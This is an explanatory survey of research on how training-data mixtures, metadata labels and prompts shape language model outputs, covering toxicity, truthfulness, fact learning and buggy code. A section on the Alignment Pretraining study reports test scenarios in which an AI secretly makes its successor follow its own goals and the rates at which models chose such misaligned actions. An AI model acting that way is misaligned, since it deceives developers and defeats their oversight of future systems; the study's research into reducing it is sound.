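Researchers can also start from an output and search the corpus for documents it may have come from. OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for the Olmo models, finds passages of the output that occur word for word in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the tool splits the output into tokens, finds the longest sequence starting from each word that also occurs in the corpus, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. The search is fast because an index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a sequence much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. In an example output about Celine Dion, the matches include her birth date and part of a sentence about winning the Eurovision Song Contest in 1988.

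Long matches are less common when a model has to work something out. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the method to Olmo-2-32B's answers to moral dilemmas and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision's share may be small because a decision can be as short as a single word, rather than because decisions are more original than the reasoning.

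An exact search also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables. The tool worked well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short pieces that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first. A lack of matches is therefore weak evidence that a model has produced something new.

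Even a perfect match doesn't show that a particular document influenced the output. If thousands of pages give Celine Dion's birth date, deleting the one that the tool finds would probably change nothing. To measure influence, researchers have to change the corpus and train again, as Kandpal and colleagues did. The missing variety in Olmo's continuations might come from duplicated documents, from too little training or partly from the test itself. Finding out would also require training several models that differ in only one of these respects.

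## Training experiments that label sources or change their share

Several groups have trained models on nearly identical text, with either labels added or the mix of sources changed. The labels came before each document and identified its source or quality, while the changes to the mix altered how much of the text came from one kind of source. The mixture formula gives a rough idea of what to expect. A label acts like a few very informative tokens at the start of a prompt, so it can move nearly all the posterior weight to one source. Changing a source's share affects only its weight before the prompt is taken into account, and the prompt may outweigh that change.

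### Web addresses before each document

The easiest label to obtain is a page's web address, since crawlers already record it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MeCo that uses these addresses in two stages. For the first 90% of training, each document has its website's domain name on a line above it. The researchers count the loss only on the document itself, so the model learns what tends to follow an address without learning to predict addresses. For the last 10%, the documents have no addresses, which prepares the model for prompts that lack one. A model that trained with addresses to the end averaged only 50.3% on ten multiple-choice tests when its prompts had no addresses.

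In the main experiment, models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM. With five solved examples in each prompt and no address, the MeCo model averaged 56.7% on the ten tests and an ordinary model averaged 55.7%. A second ordinary model, trained on 50% more data (240 billion tokens), also averaged 56.7%. However, the MeCo model was no better at predicting text. Its perplexity on held-out documents was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the first ordinary model and 12.9 for the second.

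One percentage point is a small gain, and Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, they repeated the last 10% of the ordinary model's training with three different sets of documents. The average scores were 55.5%, 55.6% and 55.7%. This does not measure variation that arises in the first 90%. Results from other model sizes and corpora are better evidence. MeCo was also ahead with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, by 0.2 to 0.6 points, and with two other corpora, by 0.8 and 1.1 points. If the method made no difference, it would come out ahead in all six comparisons, including the original one, about once in 64 times.

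Gao and colleagues then replaced each domain name with a random string, using the same string for every page from a site. The average score was still 56.7%. With topic labels of two or three words, written by another language model, it was 56.6%. With only the last part of the domain name, such as "org", it was 56.2%. The gain therefore seems to come only from learning which documents belong together. Grouping by topic worked about as well as grouping by website.

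### Addresses in the prompt

Once a model is trained, a user can put a web address before a prompt to specify the kind of page the text should come from. Gao and colleagues tested this on questions without giving the model solved examples. They used the addresses of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster, a trivia site. The table gives the MeCo model's accuracy.

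| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

On CommonsenseQA, the trivia address raised the score by 6.2 points and the 4chan address lowered it by 1.1. The test has about 1,000 questions, which gives each score a sampling error of around 1.6 points, so the 4chan drop could be chance, although that address lowered the score on all four tests. The mixture formula allows for a large gain and a small loss. Without an address, the model's accuracy reflects an average over many kinds of web page. Correct answers may follow questions only slightly less often than average on a message board, but far more often on a trivia site.

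Gao and colleagues also invented a suitable address for each of the ten tests, such as one containing the words "fact quiz master". With five solved examples in the prompt, adding these addresses raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and the ordinary model's from 55.7% to 55.8%. The gains may have been small because the five examples already showed what kind of text to expect. Since the addresses were made up, the MeCo model must have relied on the words in them. A model trained with random strings in place of addresses could not have done this, even though it matched the MeCo model on the tests without an address.

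A source's address has more effect when the prompt contains nothing else. Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model at a temperature of 0.7, with and without Wikipedia's address at the start. The address lowered the average toxicity score for both models, and lowered it more for the MeCo model. Wikipedia supplies 0.26% of DCLM's documents, so if each token gave 0.3 nats of evidence, a prompt would need 20 tokens of encyclopedic prose to reach even odds that the text was from Wikipedia. A model that has learned what addresses mean can reach those odds from the address alone.

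### A comparison of different labels

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label and found a more limited benefit. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They put labels before 90% of the documents and left the other 10% unlabelled, mixing the two throughout training. The label was the page's full URL, its educational score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, or its topic and format from Wettig and colleagues' 24 by 24 categories.

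Only full addresses lowered perplexity during training. Part of this gain may be trivial, because a full address often contains the page's title. But the model trained with full addresses also averaged 47.8% on nine tests given without addresses, when shown five solved examples, compared with 46.7% for an ordinary model. It reached the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Without examples, the scores were almost the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%. Adding the educational score to the address removed the benefit, and the five-example average fell to 46.1%.

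Fan and colleagues also trained a model with MeCo and could not reproduce its advantage. The model scored 46.7% with five examples, the same as the ordinary model, and 46.2% without examples. They suggest that differences in the training data, model or testing software might be responsible. Topic labels also helped training in Gao and colleagues' experiment but not in this one. This may be because Gao and colleagues used more specific labels, such as "technology leader biography", while Fan and colleagues used 576 fixed combinations. That difference would not explain the failure to reproduce MeCo's advantage. It therefore remains uncertain whether web addresses make a model more accurate in general.

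The evidence that labels can steer a model is stronger, and here topics worked well. Fan and colleagues used a technique that exaggerates a label's effect. Suppose the model gives a token probability p₀ without the label and p₁ with it. The software samples in proportion to

p₀ × (p₁/p₀)^γ

At γ = 0, the label has no effect, and at γ = 1, the model uses it normally. If a label raises a token's probability from 10% to 20%, setting γ to 1.5 raises it to about 28%, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

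OpenAI's GPT-4o graded continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts from 1 to 10. When the software did not exaggerate the labels' effect (γ = 1), adding a topic label and a "knowledge article" format label changed the average grade only slightly, from 8.0 to 8.3 for health and from 5.4 to 5.2 for history. When it did (γ = 1.5), the grades rose to 9.1 and 7.2. For an ordinary model, the same procedure at γ = 1.5 left the health grade unchanged and raised the history grade from 5.2 to 6.0.

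At values of γ above 1, the output no longer follows the distribution of any source in the corpus. When the prompt began "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" and the label specified a personal blog about fashion, the model continued with "of his taste in makeup" at γ = 2. At γ = 4, the reason given in the output was that he wore too much jewellery. The label made the topic very predictable and the text less accurate.

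### Labels for good and bad text

A developer can also label text by a property they want to control. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in 1.95 million documents from the Pile for toxicity. They put one marker before each acceptable sentence and a different one before each toxic sentence, then trained a model with 124 million parameters on all 3.32 billion tokens, including the toxic text. When they started the output with the marker for acceptable text, the output's average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers.

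The researchers also tried filtering out the documents with the worst scores. That reduced toxicity too, but labelling gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability. They estimated general ability by comparing the model's output with GPT-3's. In a similar test on Python code, filtering was slightly better than labelling at preventing violations of the official style guide.

These toxicity figures come from texts with no prompt apart from the marker, but a prompt may contain evidence that conflicts with the label. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods that write each sentence's toxicity into the training text, either as a number or in words, and then gave the models prompts with a label for non-toxic text. On ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts concern minority groups, the average toxicity scores for the two methods were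 22 and 19 out of 100, compared with 41 for a model without labels. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to elicit abuse, the scores were 28 and 30, compared with 31, so a label that works well on one set of prompts may do very little on another.

Labels can also affect which facts a model learns. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks of various sizes, similar to GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave details such as a person's birthday, university and employer, so they could calculate how many bits of knowledge a model had stored. In one experiment, an eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, which covered each person 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once.

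Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on a mix of useful biographies and junk. When each useful biography was repeated 100 times, the models learned up to 20 times less useful knowledge than they did from the same repetitions without the junk. This factor fell to 3 with 300 repetitions and 1.3 with 1,000. Putting a special token before every useful biography reduced the factor at 100 repetitions from 20 to 2. The token had no built-in meaning, but the model could discover that it marked text worth learning because only the facts after it were repeated.

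The effect also depended on the type of junk. When the seven eighths was many variations on 1,000 people, it did no harm, presumably because the model soon learned them. The first kind of junk was unusually hard to handle because it looked exactly like the useful text. The damage may be smaller on the real web, where a product page looks different from an encyclopedia article even without a label.

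### Thresholds in what a model learns

Allen-Zhu and Li's models recovered most of the lost knowledge with more training, but more training may barely help when the rest of the corpus is real web text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with FineWeb-Edu and trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. They varied the biographies' share of the text from 10% to 45% in steps of five percentage points. The models could complete almost none of the facts at shares up to 25%, and accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%.

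For models with 410 million parameters and biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the training mixture and reached 80% when they made up 40%. Tests at 10%, 20% and 30% would not have predicted this jump. Accuracy also jumped when the researchers kept the mixture fixed and increased the model's size. Training a small model for 16 times as long at a share of 20%, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, still left its accuracy near zero.

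Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model as having a limited capacity, M, which training divides between biographies and web text so as to minimise the loss. Learning one more bit about the biographies lowers the average loss by an amount proportional to f, the frequency with which each fact comes up. The alternative is to use that bit for web text. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants, then one more unit of capacity lowers it by

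α × A × M^(−(α+1))

While extra capacity is worth more for web text than for the biographies, the best model ignores the biographies completely. As M grows, the value of extra capacity for web text falls, until the biographies become worth learning. The threshold frequency is therefore proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

The explanation also accounts for the difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's results. Learning facts that almost never recur does not reduce loss, so random junk slows learning without permanently competing for capacity. Web text keeps competing because it always has more regularities to learn.

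Gu and colleagues tested the formula with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency, which together made up 1% of the training text. They estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text. This predicts an exponent of 1.283, but the measured exponent was 1.152. The measured value implies that a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. They also looked at three families of released base models, Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. The threshold again fell roughly as a power of model size, although the exponent differed between families.

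Removing some facts from the training data can therefore increase the number a model learns. At shares where the 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing about the 1.28 million people, the researchers discarded half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often. The model then correctly answered 37% of questions about the original set. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies instead, accuracy was again near zero because each biography appeared too rarely.

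Average accuracy on the facts in a real corpus will rarely change so suddenly. The invented biographies all have the same form and often the same frequency, so they cross the threshold together. Wikipedia contains simple and difficult facts at very different frequencies, and Gu and colleagues accept that the jump may be less visible there. If each fact has its own threshold, average accuracy would climb gradually as a source's share increased, like the curves that Kandpal and colleagues found for trivia questions. The average would then be fairly predictable, but the outcome for a single fact could still change abruptly.

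### Filters and toxic output

Toxic text in a corpus is less directly related to a model's toxic output than one might expect. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on variants of C4 and the Pile. They tried five cut-offs for removing toxic documents and four for removing documents unlike a reference set of books, Wikipedia and selected websites. They then gave the models prompts about gender, race and religion that tend to elicit toxic output, and measured the fraction of continuations with a high toxicity score.

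Removing toxic documents reduced toxic output, as expected, but also lowered accuracy on question-answering tests after further training on each task. Removing low-quality documents raised accuracy but also increased toxic output. That increase is hard to explain by a change in the share of toxic text, because the documents the classifier rated high-quality and low-quality hardly differed in toxicity. Perhaps a model that learns from better text becomes better at continuing an offensive prompt with more offensive text. Longpre and colleagues conclude that one can't predict a filter's effects from the characteristics of the text it removes.

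Li and colleagues changed the share of toxic text more directly. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 and varied the amount of added 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the total in steps of five percentage points. The corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the researchers trained two models on each. The base models' output became more toxic as the 4chan share rose to 20%. At a share of 10%, they scored 49.5 on ToxiGen, up from 41.4 without 4chan, and 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, up from 31.2.

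These increases are not proportional to the share of 4chan text, which had gone from zero to a tenth of the corpus. The models trained without any 4chan text already had high scores because the prompts were toxic and C4 itself contains some toxic pages. Under the mixture formula, the effect of the share depends on the prompt. Suppose the toxic share of a corpus rises from 2% to 12%. For a prompt with 2 nats of evidence for toxic sources, the posterior weight of those sources rises from 13% to 50%. With 6 nats, it rises only from 89% to 98%. The average effect over a set of test prompts could fall anywhere between these two increases, so a result for one set may not apply to another.

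Post-training reversed the direction of the effect. The table shows toxicity scores after instruction training and after preference training, two of the usual steps.

| 4chan share of corpus | Instruction training, ToxiGen | Preference training, ToxiGen | Preference training, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
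| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After preference training, the models that had seen 10% or 15% of 4chan text were the least toxic. Toxicity was also lowest at about 10% when Li and colleagues suppressed it by adjusting the network's internal activity while it generated text. They argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress. Instruction training had a much weaker effect, less than two points across the whole range. Anyone who forecasts toxic output from the share of toxic text therefore has to specify whether the forecast is for the base model or the assistant, and how the developer trained the assistant.

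### Text about AI

Web text also contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to research papers, and a model may draw on these when a prompt describes it as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which their blocklist found in 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other documents from the corpus. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the tokens, that showed AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

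The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions in which an AI assistant has to choose between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks. The table gives the percentage of the base models' choices that were misaligned, meaning that they went against the developers' intentions.

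| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| With added good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The added examples of good behaviour had a large effect, even on textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to specific scenarios. The examples of bad behaviour had a small effect on the first group of questions and none on the second. Each question has two options, so random choices would be misaligned half the time. A score of 51% is therefore weak evidence of a tendency to behave badly, whereas 9% shows a clear preference for behaving well.

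A drop of 36 percentage points from a share of 1% is less surprising if one counts only the text relevant to the prompt. If 0.1% of the ordinary corpus showed AI systems facing such choices, adding 1% would make the new documents about 91% of the relevant text. But from shares alone, one would also expect a large increase in misaligned choices after training on the bad examples, and that did not happen.

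The timing of the documents also mattered. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. This changed the model's choices more than spreading about 11 times as many synthetic tokens throughout training did. The mixture formula ignores the order of the documents because it assumes that the model ends up fitting the whole corpus. A developer who publishes only the total share of each source therefore leaves out information that affects the model's behaviour.

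The ordinary model made misaligned choices on 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples throughout. Both had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on bad examples also had a lower rate than the ordinary one, which resembles the reversal in the 4chan experiment. Tice and colleagues say they lack clear explanations for several of these patterns, including why the model with bad examples seemed to become better behaved during midtraining, while it was still receiving more of them.

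### What carries over to larger models

The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 2 billion. None trained on nearly as much text as Olmo 3. The experiments were this small because training takes so much computing time. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip for AI training, which is also why they trained only one model of each type. Their error bars show how much the results varied across eight versions of the prompt, not how much they would vary if someone repeated the training. The fall from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but the rise from 45% to 51% might be.

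MeCo's advantage shows no clear trend with model size that could be extrapolated to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. It was 0.2 points at 600 million parameters, 1.0 at 1.6 billion, and 0.6 at both 3 billion and 8 billion, although the largest model had only half as much training text. Li and colleagues say that the best share of toxic text, 10% in their experiment, has to be found by testing each case.

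Gu and colleagues' thresholds suggest that small experiments could be systematically misleading. Developers often train small models to decide how much of each source to use. If a source is too rare for the small model to learn, its test scores will be the same with or without that source, and a developer may conclude that the source has no value. If the measured exponent held over a hundredfold increase in model size, the threshold frequency would fall by a factor of about 200, and the larger model could have detailed knowledge of a source that the small one had not learned at all.

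## Prompt experiments on trained models

Changing a model's prompt costs far less than changing its training data. If a prompt works as evidence about the kind of document it belongs to, an abusive opening should lead to more abuse, a faulty program to more faulty code, and a claim of expertise to better work. Researchers have tested all three expectations by giving the same model different prompts. Some used base models and others used assistants, which matters because post-training changes how a model responds to a prompt.

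### Toxic continuations of harmless openings

The toxicity test that Li and colleagues used on their 4chan models comes from *RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They collected about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half, and used the first half, about 12 tokens, as a prompt. They gave these prompts to four base models (GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL) and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective, a commercial classifier, estimated how likely readers were to find each text rude or disrespectful. They counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

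Between 82% and 90% of the toxic openings led to at least one toxic continuation, depending on the model. So did 44–60% of the openings that Perspective had rated as harmless.

These percentages count the openings that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, so they are higher than the share of all continuations that were toxic. If every continuation has a probability r of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is 1 − (1 − r)²⁵. The table gives the value of r calculated from GPT-2's results with this formula. If some openings are riskier than others, the true average must be higher than the figure given.

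| Prompt for GPT-2 | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Minimum average rate per continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 1.6% |
| Harmless opening | 48% | 2.6% |
| Toxic opening | 88% | 8.1% |

The harmless openings were also not typical of harmless text. Gehman and colleagues chose equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so about half of the full sentences were toxic, but only 22% of the openings were. More than a third of the harmless openings must have come from sentences that turned toxic later. A harmless opening can still make an insult likely, for instance if it breaks off after "full of" or a quotation mark.

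The worst openings were largely the same across models. For 1,225 openings, every model produced at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 or more. Most of these openings were either toxic themselves or had one of the features just described. A forecaster who looked only for offensive words would miss the second group, but might catch it by asking how such sentences usually end.

A prompt can quickly outweigh a label in CTRL, a model trained with labels for different kinds of text. When Gehman and colleagues gave it only the Wikipedia label, its output was much less toxic than that of the other models. When they added a harmless opening after the label, however, it produced at least one toxic continuation 44% of the time, compared with 50% when the label was for general web text. The mixture formula would predict something like this, because the label gives Wikipedia a high initial weight,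 and a dozen tokens that are very unlikely in an encyclopedia would remove most of it.

*GLaM* (2021) reports that a large model's continuations of these openings were about as toxic as the openings, whereas the human continuations were not. It treats this as a sign that prompts influence models too strongly. But the way Gehman and colleagues selected the sentences distorts the human figures. A sentence needs only one offensive half to count as toxic, so a toxic opening in this dataset often has a mild ending. In ordinary text, toxic openings presumably have toxic endings more often.

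More recent base models still follow the tone of the prompt. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2022–2024 on a different set of toxic and non-toxic prompts, again using Perspective. The table gives their "toxicity probability" for two models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
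|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 79.3% | 4.7% |

They define the measure too loosely to compare it with the 2020 results, but the differences within the table are large. Post-training greatly reduced toxicity after harmless prompts but reduced it much less after toxic ones. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) also found a reduction in all four Llama and Gemma models it compared. The size of the reduction varies a good deal between tests. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), the probability of toxic output in English, French, German and Spanish was 0.48 for the base version of Llama 2 7B and 0.007 for the chat version.

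The classifier is another source of uncertainty, because its owner retrains it without always telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the 2020 openings with Perspective in February 2023 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. They also rescored the output of 37 models on a public leaderboard, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place. A forecast that 3% of a model's continuations will be toxic therefore means little without the classifier and the date. Comparisons between prompts are safer if researchers score all the text at the same time.

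### Questions with a popular wrong answer

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the standard experiment on truthfulness. The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The base model GPT-3 answered them at a temperature of 0 with each of several prompts. The default prompt was a list of trivia questions with answers, and others encouraged the model to be more or less truthful.

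GPT-3 answered truthfully 58% of the time with the best prompt, which encouraged truthfulness, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Lin and colleagues counted any answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was always acceptable. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the person's, which means 37% of the model's answers were truthful but uninformative. Changing the prompt significantly affected the share of truthful answers but not the share that were both true and informative. The prompt seems to have made GPT-3 more likely to avoid questions, but no better at answering them.

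Larger models in the same family were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model generated a statement that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest generated a prediction of seven years of bad luck. This is what one would expect if the models imitate web text, since a model that predicts the text better also reproduces its superstitions more accurately.

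The questions may instead have been confusing in some other way, particularly since Lin and colleagues had dropped many that GPT-3 consistently got right. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these questions, and the largest did well. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference to the scores. The tendency for larger models to do worse on the original questions also appeared in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which weren't used to choose the questions. These results are good evidence for imitation, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other weaknesses in how the models handle meaning.

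Lin and colleagues chose questions where popular belief is often wrong, so the 58% is not an estimate of GPT-3's accuracy on questions in general. They later added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. These models did better, but the best of them was still far below the human score.

A model can also follow common text against explicit instructions in the prompt. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Most of the models were base models. In one winning task, the prompt gave examples of sentences copied exactly, then a sentence with a spelling mistake to copy. Small models usually reproduced the mistake, while larger ones were more likely to correct it. In another task, the prompt redefined a familiar symbol, such as by setting π to 462, and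 larger models were more likely to keep using the usual meaning.

In these tasks the prompt conflicts with the training corpus, and larger models seem to give more weight to the corpus. This pattern is not reliable, because on several of the winning tasks performance fell with size and then rose again in the largest PaLM models. A trend seen in small models may therefore reverse in larger ones.

### Programs that already contain a bug

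Code allows a stricter measure of quality because researchers can run it. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, started with correct solutions to short Python problems and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus. They kept the altered programs that failed at least one test and cut each off after the bug. Four base models trained on code then tried to finish each program, given a description of what it should do. The table shows how often a single attempt passed every test.

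| Model | Correct opening | Opening with one bug | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| CodeGen 2B | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| InCoder 1B | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| InCoder 6B | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

A single wrong operator in a half-finished solution made the models do worse than if they had started from scratch. The results were similar with real mistakes from programming contests, where the success rate fell from 24–38% to 1–4%.

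The task is hard for a simple reason: the model can't go back and edit the buggy opening, so it has to detect the bug and write code that compensates for it. A continuation that would have been perfect after the correct opening will usually fail. Imitation of careless programmers may also contribute. A bug is more likely in careless code, so it should make the model give more weight to careless authors, whose code tends to contain further bugs.

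Dinh and colleagues' analysis of the failures favours the simpler explanation. In 90% of cases, CodeGen 2B's most common continuations were the same with the bug as without it. A model that had switched to imitating worse programmers would have written something different. In other cases the bug changed the output, but the model still failed to work around it, perhaps because good code rarely contains such workarounds.

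Token probabilities often contained the information needed to find the bug. In one test, Dinh and colleagues looked for the line containing a token whose probability was far below that of the most likely alternative. They had a second model rewrite that line before CodeGen 2B finished the program, which raised the success rate from 3.1% to 24.9%. A language model can thus assign a low probability to an operator and still continue the program as if the correct one were there. Similarly, the larger models in McKenzie and colleagues' copying task wrote the usual word in place of the misspelled one.

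In a later experiment, Guo, Ye and colleagues (*LLMs are Bug Replicators*, 2025) tested models on 546 bugs that developers had since fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave each model the code up to the faulty line, so the prompt did not contain the mistake, and compared the model's next line with both the faulty line and its corrected version. As a baseline, they also had the models complete ordinary lines, from the same file where possible. Three of the models were OpenAI chat models, and the other four appear to have been base versions of open models. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

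| Model | Corrected line | Original faulty line | Ordinary line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 27.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9% | 16.7% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 10.8% | 29.9% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 10.4% | 7.7% | 26.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 6.2% | 3.3% | 18.5% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 5.7% | 4.9% | 15.6% |
| CodeGen 350M | 5.5% | 4.8% | 16.7% |

All the models reproduced ordinary lines more often than corrected ones. Careless authors probably don't explain the difference, because most of the ordinary lines came from the same files as the corrected ones and were presumably written by much the same people.

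Memory of both versions better explains GPT-4o's results. The model reproduced one version or the other in 55.5% of cases, far more often than it reproduced ordinary lines, so it had probably seen the code both before and after the fix. A model that remembers both versions will produce each one less often. The other six models reproduced the two versions combined less often than ordinary lines, so the lines that had caused trouble for programmers were probably harder for these models to predict too.

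Guo and colleagues emphasise that many of the mistakes were exact copies of old bugs. Among lines closer to the faulty version than to the corrected one, the share of exact copies ranged from 15% for Gemma to 83% for GPT-4o. The abstract reports an average of 44%, but the counts for the individual models give about 40% overall. Knowing whether a faulty version had been widely published would therefore help someone forecast a line of code.

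### Spelling, layout and scoring

Correcting mistakes in a programming problem's description also tests the idea of careless authors. If poor English suggests a poor programmer, the corrected description should produce better code. In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 3,566 prompts from nine code-generation benchmarks and found that 82% had at least one flaw, such as a spelling mistake, a badly formatted comment or an unhelpful function name. They corrected the flaws in one popular benchmark and gave both versions to three base models and two post-trained ones.

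Correcting the spelling and grammar of 22 Java prompts made little difference. The success rate on a single attempt rose for two models and fell for three, with changes ranging from −3.4 to +2.1 percentage points. With so few prompts, these changes could easily be due to chance, and they don't support the idea that tidier English leads to better code.

Some of the other corrections had large effects, but these probably came from the scoring. In six Java prompts, the function's name did not match its purpose. After the researchers renamed the functions, every model scored zero on these problems, including GPT-3.5, which had previously solved them 88% of the time. The tests were most likely still calling the functions by their old names, so even a correct program would have failed.

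The Python results are also suspicious. StarCoder solved 76% of the original Java problems but only 4% of the Python ones, even though the version used for Python had extra training on that language. Two of the models also have identical results for the fully corrected Python prompts, which looks like a copying error. Siddiq and colleagues report no consistent trend across models and languages. Given these problems, the experiment can't establish whether layout matters. It does show how easily a scoring fault can be mistaken for a model's sensitivity to wording.

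The experiments with "Okay" and with web addresses showed that models can be sensitive to wording. Rewording the TruthfulQA questions, however, hardly changed the average score, though changes on individual questions may have cancelled out.

Under the mixture account, the effects differ because "okay" pointed to one kind of training text, whereas a spelling mistake occurs in so many kinds that it provides little evidence about the answer. On this view, the number of characters changed predicts the effect poorly, and a forecaster needs to know what tends to follow the new wording in the corpus.

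### Claims of skill and requests for effort

Users often begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested the effect of such statements on seven post-trained models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated text from Chinese to English. One version of each prompt ended by calling the model "world-class" at the task, and the other called it "skilled". Three other language models then chose the better text without seeing the prompts, and the researchers took the majority verdict and excluded ties.

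They also compared prompts with and without a strong appeal to do good work. The table shows how often the judges preferred the text from the prompt with the strong appeal. A rate of 50% would mean the appeal had no effect.

| Task | "World-class" over "skilled" | Appeal for effort over none |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 74.4% | 84.0% |
| Grant abstracts | 60.8% | 80.6% |
| Incident reports | 55.1% | 80.7% |
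| Translation | 54.4% | 61.8% |
| Average | 61.2% | 76.8% |

The claim of greater skill helped on average, but its effect on incident reports and translation was small enough to be due to chance. The gain was statistically clear in only 10 of the 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 25 for the appeal for effort, so someone who added "world-class" to a prompt for a particular model could not count on an improvement.

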